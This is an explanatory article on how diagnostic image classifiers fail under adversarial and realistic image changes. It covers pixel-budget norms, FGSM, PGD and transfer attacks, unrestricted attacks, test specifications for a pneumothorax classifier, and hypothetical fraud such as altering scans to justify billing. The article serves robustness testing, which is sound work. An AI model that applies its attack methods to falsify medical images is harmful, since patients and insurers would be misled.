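# How medical imaging classifiers fail under image changes that small pixel budgets do not cover

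## Diagnostic classifiers, adversarial examples and pixel budgets

A diagnostic image classifier takes a medical image, such as a radiograph, CT scan, MRI scan, mammogram or ultrasound image, and returns a score for each disease or finding it was built to detect. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images. As with neural networks that classify photographs, someone can often deliberately alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a human reader would interpret it as before. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Most of their work allows only very small changes to pixel values. Many changes that happen in a radiology department, such as a different exposure or a patient standing slightly askew, are large by that measure, so most published tests leave them out.

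### From image to disease scores

The software first resizes the image, often to 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the grey values so that black is 0 and white is 1. A radiograph has one brightness value per pixel, so at that size the network receives a grid of 50,176 numbers. Layers of small filters pass over this grid. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones respond to larger structures, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the responses for each finding. This sum, called the logit, can be any number. A logistic function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Logits of −2, 0 and 2 become scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

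Networks that classify photographs usually end in a softmax function. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this standard design, in which the class scores add up to one and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Softmax works for pictures that show either a cat or a truck, but it suits chest X-rays badly because one film can show several findings. A patient with heart failure may have an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a pacemaker, and under softmax one score can rise only if others fall. Chest X-ray models are therefore usually multi-label, which means that each finding gets its own logistic score and the scores need not add up to a fixed total.

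During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels using a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. For a finding that is present, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of its score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight of the network (the gradient), then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Attacks use the same method, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

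Before a score can be used for diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold for each finding, above which the software flags the film. Suppose three chest films with a collapsed lung score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four without one score 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the software catches two of the three cases and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.25, it catches all three but also raises one false alarm.

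AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The seven films give twelve diseased-healthy pairs, and the diseased film scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 0.92. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same during a failure that a clinic would notice at once. If a change to the images halved all seven scores, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but at the old threshold of 0.5 the software would find no collapsed lung in any of the films.

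### The norm-bounded problem

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) start from the broadest accepted definition, that an adversarial example is any input that someone constructs so that the model's output differs from the true label. This definition is impractical to apply because a search may try thousands of candidate images, and only a person can supply the true label of each. Researchers therefore begin with a clean (unaltered) image whose label they know, allow only a small change, and assume that the label stays the same.

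Written out, with x for the clean image, y for its label, f for the classifier, L for the loss and δ for the change to the pixels, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, use this form for medical images with p set to infinity. The number ε is the pixel budget. The double bars stand for the p-norm, a measure of the size of the whole change:

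‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Pixel budgets usually limit the size of an image change as measured by one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If one pixel rises by 0.03, another falls by 0.04 and the rest stay the same, then ℓ0 is 2, ℓ2 is 0.05 and ℓ∞ is 0.04. Authors often write ℓ∞ budgets in steps of 1/255, the gap between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image, and 8/255, or about 0.031, is a common choice.

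*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of small image changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, every change increases the logit. The total increase is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the logit rises by 15.7, which is enough to take a score of 0.12 to almost 1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the logit by about 0.07.

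Real networks are not linear, but they show the same contrast. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) tested a skin-lesion classifier in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, which they believed was the first study of adversarial examples in medical image computing. The classifier's accuracy was 81% on clean images, 76% under random noise and 63% on average under attacks. The noisy and attacked images were equally similar to the originals on a standard index.

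Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

One step is a crude way to climb, because the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss a little further off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

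xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)))

The symbol Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region when a step leaves it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its clean value back to exactly ε away. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction from its clean value, and the projection undoes a fifth. Most implementations also clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result remains a valid image.

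A PGD search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse cases could exist. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded against it every time. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, but guaranteeing robustness requires a proof, called a certificate, which covers only the stated budget.

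FGSM and PGD use the network's gradient, which an attacker needs the weights to compute. Attacks with this full access are called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on a model whose weights are available, then tries them on the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, combined black-box and transfer attacks. They used 800 queries to a commercial classifier to train a substitute, then made adversarial images on the substitute and tried them on the commercial classifier. Amazon's service misclassified 96% of the images and Google's 89%. The terms are not used consistently. Paschali and colleagues call their attacks black-box, but they generated the images on independently trained models, so in the stricter sense these are transfer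 attacks. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

If a technician's settings make a radiograph 10% brighter, a pixel of value 0.6 becomes 0.66. That change of 0.06, or about 15/255, is nearly twice a budget of 8/255. A 10% gain stays within the budget only where the image is darker than about 0.31, and much of the heart, spine and diaphragm on an ordinary chest film is brighter than that. A uniform change of 0.06 also exceeds the budget when measured by the ℓ2 norm. Over a 224 by 224 single-channel image, its length is 0.06 × 224, or 13.4, while the largest change that 8/255 permits has length 7.0. Yet a radiologist would read both versions of the radiograph the same way, and many would adjust the brightness on the workstation anyway.

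Geometric changes are a worse problem for pixel budgets. Consider an image 224 pixels high, with a sharp vertical edge running its full height and pixel values of 0.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other. Shifting the edge sideways by one pixel, about 2 mm on a detector 43 cm wide, changes every pixel in one column by 0.6. That is about nineteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the change has an ℓ2 length of 9.0. No PGD search within that budget can reach the shifted image, however many steps it takes.

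A small pixel budget can also permit changes that matter to the diagnosis. For example, a faint nodule might cover 80 pixels, each 0.03 brighter than the lung around it. Painting it out changes no pixel by more than 0.03, which is within the budget, and the ℓ2 length of the change is only 0.27.

| Change to a 224 by 224 image | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ2 length | Largest change (ℓ∞) | Same diagnosis? |
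|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 brighter everywhere | 50,176 | 13.4 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Sharp edge shifted by one pixel | 224 | 9.0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Faint nodule painted out | 80 | 0.27 | 0.03 | No |
| Largest change that 8/255 allows | 50,176 | 7.0 | 0.031 | Depends on the pattern |

The figures are invented to illustrate the ordering of the changes. By all three norms, the smallest of the first three changes is the one that removes the disease, so no ε can include the other two and exclude that one. An ℓ∞ budget, for example, must be at least 0.06 to include the brighter image but below 0.03 to exclude the image with the nodule erased. A classifier that passes a test at 8/255 (about 0.031) on the nodule image must therefore still report a nodule after someone has erased it.

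*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a failure in its own right. An ordinary attack exploits a classifier that is too sensitive by changing its output without changing the true label. The paper's "invariance-based" adversarial examples change the true label while the output stays the same, which exploits a classifier that is not sensitive enough. In the extreme case, a program that answers "no finding" to every image is useless even though no perturbation can change its output.

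Tramèr and colleagues, an overlapping group, then measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5 for human readers, but models trained for robustness still classified it as a 3. The group also tested a model certified to keep its correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered images within that budget so that people read them as different digits. The model's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically sound, but it guaranteed an unchanged label, which was wrong for images that people now read as a different digit.

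These percentages cannot be used to estimate how often the problem arises in radiology, because a budget of 0.4 is about 13 times as large as 8/255 and digits are nearly pure black and white. The reason to worry about radiographs is that some findings are faint, as the nodule arithmetic shows. Using a better distance measure is not an easy solution either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks label-preserving changes as smaller than label-changing ones is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

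Small-norm attacks are still worth running as a baseline because they readily make radiology models fail. Mądry and colleagues defined the problem for a general set of allowed changes. They studied the ℓ∞ budget as one example and left better notions of visual similarity to future work. Choosing the set of allowed changes for a medical image is as much a clinical question as a mathematical one.

### Attacks without a norm

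Computer-vision researchers began to drop the norm in earnest in 2018. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) required only that a person still recognise the same object. Their method shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph by random amounts, with up to 1,000 tries per image, and keeps every pixel's brightness fixed. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand PGD fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so its resistance to small changes gave it almost no protection. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, although Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that this would carry over to other kinds of semantic change. The attack has no direct use on a radiograph, which has no hue and varies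 only in brightness, the channel the attack holds fixed.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) also did without a clean starting image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier and human judgement disagree, which makes norm-bounded examples a special case. To find such images, they trained a generative model, a network that produces new pictures of a requested class, and searched for inputs that made it produce pictures the target classifier got wrong. Five crowd workers voted on what each picture showed. One target was a digit classifier with a certificate that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Of the digits generated to attack it, 88.8% both fooled the classifier and looked to the voters like the intended digit. Song and colleagues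 note that this does not break the certificate, because the generated digits are not small changes to existing images.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. An attacker could submit any picture that every human judge agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. Brown and colleagues also wrote that defending a model against small pixel changes does not protect it against small rotations.

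These researchers disagree about whether the altered image must also look unmodified. Song and colleagues do not require it. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020), who recolour and retexture ordinary photographs in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, do aim for realism, and they criticise Hosseini and Poovendran's images as easy for people to spot. The definition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes it the last of three formal conditions: people must give the original and the altered image the same label, the model must get the altered one wrong, and human ratings of how modified the two look must agree within a set tolerance. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested six published attacks, three based on colour and three on generative models, with 346 participants, and none met the last condition.

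For medical images, the first condition is the harder one to check. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because anybody can tell them apart, and they threw out every picture on which their judges disagreed. Researchers testing a radiology classifier cannot discard doubtful cases so freely, because reading faint and disputed findings is a large part of a radiologist's job.

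## Deciding which image changes a test should allow

A robustness test without a pixel budget needs some other limit on image changes, because otherwise an attacker could replace the scan with an unrelated photograph. The tester therefore has to decide which altered images to permit (the perturbation set), what must stay the same in them (usually the diagnosis), and how to search the set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that many papers on defences never clearly stated such rules, so readers had to infer them from the experiments.

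### The general form

A perturbation set, as Wong and Kolter (2020) informally define it in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, contains the images that count as equivalent to the original. To make this usable, a tester can write the change as a function T that takes the clean image x and a list of settings θ and returns an altered image. With Θ for the permitted settings, the attacker's problem becomes:

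maximise L(f(T(x, θ)), y) over θ in Θ, where T(x, θ) must still show y

The condition at the end excludes any setting that changes the diagnosis. In a norm-bounded attack, θ holds a separate change for every pixel, T(x, θ) = x + θ, and Θ contains every θ with ‖θ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Researchers usually leave out the diagnosis condition for these attacks and rely on a small ε to keep the diagnosis the same. For a change in brightness, T(x, θ) = θx, where θ is a single number and Θ might run from 0.9 to 1.1.

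Brightness changes and norm-bounded changes need very different searches. A tester can try 21 brightness values in steps of 0.01 and be fairly sure of missing nothing important. A norm-bounded attack can change each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image separately. Even with only two values per pixel, there are 2 to the power of 50,176 combinations, so the attacker has to follow the gradient and may miss the most damaging change.

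Some image changes have no convenient formula. For these, Wong and Kolter collect pairs of images, one an altered version of the other, and train a generator g to reproduce the alteration. The allowed set is then every image g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and z is a short code that steers the generator. The norm limits the code rather than limiting the pixels directly. They learned a set of lighting changes from photographs of the same scenes under different lights, then trained models to withstand those changes.

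They also propose checking that a learned set contains a close match for every real altered image and assigns real alterations high probability. A generator could pass both checks and still produce images no scanner would, or images that show a different disease. Collecting the pairs is difficult in radiography because a second film means a second dose of radiation. A tester would have to rely on repeat films that patients needed anyway, or on phantoms (objects built to imitate the body).

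### What must stay the same

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what the altered input must preserve. The strictest rule requires that nobody can tell the altered input from the original. The next rule, content preservation, allows obvious changes as long as the subject survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop the picture to escape automatic detection, and viewers tolerate the cropping. Looser rules allow any input that looks real, any input that carries the required content (as spam must carry its advertisement), or any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker needed to follow the strictest rule.

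Most tests of radiology classifiers fit the content-preserving rule, under which the altered film must show the same patient with the same disease but may be visibly darker or tilted. A fully generated film that depicts no real patient falls under a looser rule because there is no original to preserve.

When a film can show several findings, "the same disease" has to be defined for each one. Digitally erasing a chest drain leaves a collapsed lung as it was, but it changes the correct answer for "support device". If an edit adds or removes the disease itself, the correct answer for that disease changes, and the tester should check whether the classifier's score changes to match.

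Radiologists also disagree about unaltered films. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a study of chest radiographs in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 on the κ scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study it cites, consensus rose from 41.8% after the first independent readings to 96.8% after the readers adjudicated their differences. If a tester starts from a film that readers already dispute, a different diagnosis after the image is altered may only reflect a different reader. It is safer to start from films whose label has been adjudicated or settled by a later CT scan or biopsy.

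### Four families of change

| Family | Possible causes | Settings to search | How to assure the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition (exposure, contrast, noise) | Technician, scanner, processing software | Usually one to a few dozen | Radiologists view the extremes of each range |
| Geometry (tilt, shift, scale, warping) | Patient position, detector alignment, cropping | Four for tilt, shift and scale; thousands for free warping | Check that the anatomy stays in the frame; read warped images one by one |
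| Generated image | Someone with a generative model | A text prompt, a code of many numbers, or both | Radiologists read every image |
| Local edit (lesions, devices, markers) | Routine care, or someone who edits the file | A few for pasting a fixed object; one per pixel for an optimised patch | Radiologists read the edited area and the rest of the film |

An image change with more settings gives a search more ways to find a failure, but it also makes it harder to guarantee that the diagnosis still holds. A radiologist who can read a film at both ends of a brightness range can usually read it in between, but free warping has no equivalent pair of extremes to check. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a smooth warp that narrows the heart can remove the finding and still leave a convincing film.

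Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that hospitals take medical images with standard positioning and exposure. They consider this a weakness because an attack on a radiograph doesn't have to work under the changing light and viewpoints that a self-driving car encounters. Testers can also use these standards as a starting point for deciding how much positioning and exposure may vary.

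Image changes in the same family can have different causes. Uneven brightness across a film can come from the equipment or from a bias-field attack that deliberately imitates it. A chest drain appears in an image because of ordinary treatment, but *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) belongs with the CT and mammogram tampering studies, in which researchers act as an attacker who falsifies the signs of disease.

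### The dispute over realism

Finlayson and colleagues argue that people have financial reasons to attack medical classifiers. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost up to $272 billion in 2011, and they describe "upcoding", in which providers choose the billing codes that pay the most. They expect insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they pay. A dermatologist could then alter pictures of borderline moles to justify surgery. A drug company could alter chest scans so that a trial appeared to succeed. An insurer could alter eye images to hide mild disease and avoid paying for operations.

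All three scenarios are hypothetical. The paper also describes a real dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, but his case did not involve a classifier. Several of the same researchers repeated the warning in *Science* in 2019. According to Harvard Law School's summary, they argued that the industry's systems and incentives may make medicine uniquely susceptible.

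The warning did not come with a documented attack. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* that no such attacks had yet been found in healthcare AI, although upcoding was extremely common. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of the *Science* authors worked, wrote that adversarial examples of any kind had not yet had a significant impact in the real world. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, wrote that malicious cases are "hardly found in real life". These statements are several years old, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Finlayson and colleagues chose borderline images for their dermatology scenario because expert review would be unlikely to expose the fraud.

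Someone who wants to commit fraud also may not need an adversarial change to do it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The medical equivalent would be to submit another patient's film. Finlayson and colleagues reasonably answer that X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing the new film with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial change would pass that check because the film would still be identifiable as the patient's own.

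However, the safeguard that Finlayson and colleagues propose weakens the case for testing small pixel changes. Imaging devices would store a hash, a short code computed from the file, as soon as they create an image. Changing one pixel by one grey level alters an ordinary cryptographic hash, just as repainting the whole lung does, so a fraudster would gain nothing by staying within a small budget. Changes made before the device records the image would pass the check, including an odd exposure or the patterned sticker on a camera lens that Finlayson and colleagues also suggest. If hospitals adopted the safeguard, most of the attacks that remained practical would be ones that a small pixel budget excludes.

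Testers also often assume more access to the model than an outsider would have. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies for *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* and found that only five went beyond white-box attacks. They consider white-box access unrealistic but still useful for studying the worst case.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects to treating image changes as a security problem. Staff who work with automated systems learn to adjust the input when the system is wrong, which he calls a workaround. For example, a doctor who can see a collapsed lung might reprocess the film until the software flags it too. If nobody knows the true diagnosis, an observer cannot tell whether an attacker changed the image to cause an error or a doctor changed it to correct one. Slee concludes that hashing would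 block both kinds of change, and that treating doctors as the most likely attackers adopts the point of view of the insurer or the software vendor. Tests have a similar problem, because a search that starts from films with doubtful labels may count corrections as failures.

Calivá and colleagues want these tests even if nobody ever attacks a scan, because average accuracy hides failures on rare cases, which in medicine may be the ones that show disease. They searched for small synthetic features that a network failed to reproduce when it reconstructed knee MRI from incomplete data, then trained the network to preserve them. A second network then missed fewer real abnormalities in the reconstructed scans.

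In radiology, variation in exposure and position is a stronger reason to test than fraud, because it happens every day and fraud against an image classifier is still mostly hypothetical. A tester who claims to measure security should say who the attacker is, what they can alter, and what they would gain.

### The case for keeping norm budgets

A norm budget defines exactly which changes a test allows. Two groups that test at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm allow the same changes if they scale their images the same way, whereas they could interpret "realistic variation in exposure" very differently. An exact definition also makes guarantees possible. Wong and Kolter stress that both certified defences and training against attacks need a mathematically defined set of changes, and the norm ball is the most studied such set.

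Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty defence papers that used much the same norm-bounded rules, but knew of no applied work that had used those rules to secure a real system. They also doubt that the scores are as comparable as they look. Later, stronger attacks had shown 18 published defences to be less robust than reported, so a score at a given ε depends heavily on how hard someone tried to break the model.

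When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the pixel budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255 on chest X-rays, one measure of accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget includes every image that the smaller one allows. They suspected that 25 attack steps were too few to search the larger space.

The brightness test "multiply every pixel by a number between 0.80 and 1.25" is just as exact as the norm budget "8/255", so exactness is less of an advantage for norm budgets than it seems. Norm budgets do have a decade of shared practice and software behind them, which is a good reason to run them as a baseline but not a reason to leave out the brightness test.

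### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

After choosing the set, the tester still has to decide how much failure within it matters. Under the worst-case standard, a film fails if the classifier errs at even one permitted setting. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a softer standard. The tester chooses a probability distribution over the settings and a tolerance ρ, and a film fails only if:

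P[f errs on T(x, θ)] > ρ

With ρ = 0.05, the classifier can misclassify a film under up to 5% of the random changes and still pass. Robey and colleagues write the definition for additive pixel changes but note that their results also apply to more general ones. They argue that a few rare changes account for most of the difficulty of worst-case training, which often lowers accuracy on clean images.

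The standards can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A misreads each of 1,000 films under 1% of the permitted changes, and model B misreads ten films under every change and the other 990 under none.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over random changes | 99% | 99% |
| Films read correctly under every change | 0% | 99% |
| Films read correctly under at least 95% of changes | 100% | 99% |

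An attacker who can choose the settings will make model A get every film wrong. Someone worried only about random variation might still prefer A, because B gets ten patients wrong whether or not anyone alters the films.

However, the probabilistic result is only reliable if the chosen distribution matches the tilts that occur in practice. Suppose that the permitted tilts are spread evenly from −5 to +5 degrees and that model A fails only between 4.9 and 5 degrees, which is 1% of the range. In a room whose detector is tilted by 4.95 degrees, A would misread every film. A worst-case search would have found this problem, which is a good reason to run one even when no attacker is expected.

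Random sampling suits the probabilistic standard. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 random changes to a film, the tester can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of all such changes, but this does not show how it handles the worst case. When the tester suspects a specific weakness, a deliberate edit, such as removing one chest drain from the film, is the right choice. The result shows how the classifier responds to that edit, but supports neither a probabilistic nor a worst-case claim about a whole range of changes.

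Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that probabilistic robustness is more relevant to medical practice than worst-case robustness. One of their classifiers had 90.68% accuracy on clean images of bowel tissue, but its probabilistic robustness was 62.84% and 76.83% in two brightness tests and 40.20% under motion blur. These are microscope images, so the numbers do not carry over to radiology. Their formal definition still draws perturbations from a norm ball, which does not suit blur and brightness changes well.

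### A specification for a pneumothorax classifier

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. On a chest film, the main sign is often the pleural line, a thin pale line along the edge of the partly collapsed lung. A written specification for testing a classifier on exposure and rotation could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting films | 200 frontal films with a pneumothorax and 200 without, each with a label from CT or an adjudicating panel |
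| Exposure | Multiply all pixel values by g, from 0.80 to 1.25, then clip them to the range 0 to 1 |
| Rotation | Tilt the film in its own plane by φ, from −5° to +5°, before reducing it to 224 by 224 pixels |
| What must stay the same | The pleural line stays visible wherever it was visible before; the tops of both lungs stay in the frame; films without a pneumothorax gain no line that resembles one |
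| Reader check | Before anyone runs the classifier, two radiologists view each film at the extremes and narrow its range if it breaks a condition |
| Search | Try 10 values of g with 11 values of φ, then 300 random pairs |
| Failure | A film that the classifier read correctly when clean crosses the threshold, which the tester set beforehand |

The grid has 110 combinations per film, including the clean image, or 44,000 images in all. A tester can manage that many and does not need access to the classifier's weights.

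The visibility condition matters most for bright parts of the film. Suppose part of the pleural line has a value of 0.82 and crosses a rib with a value of 0.80. At g = 1.25 the two values become 1.025 and 1.00, clipping turns both into 1, and that part of the line disappears. A classifier that then reports no pneumothorax may be right about what the changed image shows. At g = 1.20 the values are 0.98 and 0.96 and the line remains visible, so the radiologists might set 1.20 as the upper limit of g for this film.

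A tilt of 5 degrees pushes a point in one upper corner about 9 pixels off the top of a 224-pixel image. This could crop out some of the air, which tends to collect at the top of the lung in an upright patient. The specification puts the tilt before shrinking because a pleural line may be a millimetre thick or less, while one pixel of the small image covers about 2 mm. Rotating the small image would blur what remains of the line.

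The two ranges also simplify what happens in an X-ray room. Digital systems correct brightness automatically, so a low dose may show up mainly as extra noise. The range for g covers only the brightness error that remains after this correction. When radiographers call a film "rotated", they usually mean the patient had turned to one side, which changes how the heart, spine and ribs overlap, and tilting a flat image cannot reproduce that change in overlap. A hospital could replace the invented ranges with the spread of brightness and tilt in its own archive, as long as it did so before seeing any results.

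## Running small-norm attacks as the baseline

The specification for the pneumothorax classifier covered exposure and rotation. Before testing either, the tester should run a norm-bounded attack on the same 400 films. The result helps interpret the later tests, since a classifier that changes its answer when each pixel moves by 1/255 is fragile even without a change in exposure or rotation. But a badly run attack can be too weak, which makes a fragile model look robust and any new kind of image change look more dangerous by comparison.

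### Stating the budget

An attack budget such as ε = 0.02 can be interpreted only if the tester states the norm and the pixel scale. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a chest X-ray classifier with ε = 0.021, which they describe as 2.1% of the full intensity range. Their pipeline also normalises the images, which divides pixel values by about 0.225. If the attack software applied ε after that step, the actual budget was about 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 1.2/255 instead of 5.4/255. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, rescale their images to a range of −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 on their scale would therefore be 4/255 on the usual one.

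CT requires another conversion. Scanners record density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, and software maps a chosen window of that scale to the range from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.004 is a change of 1.6 HU in a soft-tissue window 400 HU wide, but 6 HU in a lung window 1,500 HU wide. Two CT studies can therefore report the same ε but allow different changes in density.

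The file format matters for very small budgets. The smallest budget that Ghamizi and colleagues tried on chest X-rays was 0.5/255, which is half a grey level in an 8-bit file. An 8-bit file cannot store half a level, so saving the image would either undo the change or double it. A 12-bit file has 4,096 levels and could store the change as a shift of about eight levels. The safest course is to save each altered image in the format that the classifier would receive, then reload it before recording the score.

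### Searching hard enough

A PGD search needs enough steps to cross the permitted region several times. With steps of ε/10, a pixel takes 20 steps to move from one limit to the other, so 100 steps allow five crossings. If doubling the number of steps makes more films fail, the first search was too short. Even if it doesn't, the search may be stuck in a poor region, so it should also restart from several random points within the budget. A film counts as a failure if any restart finds an error. If each restart had an independent 30% chance of finding one, ten restarts would find at least one 97% of the time. Real restarts tend to get stuck in similar places, so they help less than that.

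A gradient-based attack can fail for a purely numerical reason when the model is very confident. When the logit for a finding that is present reaches about 18, the score rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient of the loss becomes zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it leaves the film unchanged and the film passes the test. Using the gradient of the logit instead of the loss avoids this problem.

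Ghamizi and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth makes random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

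The standard version of AutoAttack does not fit most chest X-ray models, because it assumes that each image has one correct class. One of its loss functions also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, and a yes-or-no classifier has no third score. For a multi-label model, the tester can attack one finding at a time, for example by pushing the pneumothorax logit down on films with a pneumothorax and up on films without one. An attack on the combined loss for all findings may instead use its pixel budget to change the score for a finding outside the test, such as hernia.

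### Checks that expose a faulty baseline

An attack should never become less successful as its pixel budget ε grows, but this happened in Gabriel and Yusuf's results. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common chest X-ray network, to separate COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal films, then attacked it on 150 test images with a single-step gradient attack. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean images to 62.0% at ε = 0.021, then rose to 64.0% at ε = 0.043, a difference of only three films. It fell to 34.7%, about the level of guessing, only at ε = 0.3, which would visibly ruin any film. A multi-step search would probably have found more errors at the smallest budget.

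The tester can prevent such reversals by starting each larger-budget search from the worst image found at the previous budget. The tester can also check the search at ε = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At that budget the attacker can turn every film into the same flat grey, so the classifier must give diseased and healthy films the same label. If accuracy stays above what a single label for every film would achieve, the search contains a mistake.

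Gabriel and Yusuf also point out that scanner calibration and JPEG compression change pixels by similar amounts, and infer that clinical systems may already be failing in routine use. Their experiment doesn't support this, because it tested deliberate changes, which do far more harm than random ones of the same size.

Attack success that stays flat as the budget grows is as suspicious as success that falls. Curl and colleagues tested whether attacks made on one network transfer to others, using seven networks, seven attacks and four sets of images, of which only CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, is radiology. They bounded the change in the ℓ∞ norm at five levels from 2/255 to 32/255. Across these levels, white-box success against the convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and transfer success between 75.5% and 79.0%. They conclude that success is largely independent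 of the size of the change.

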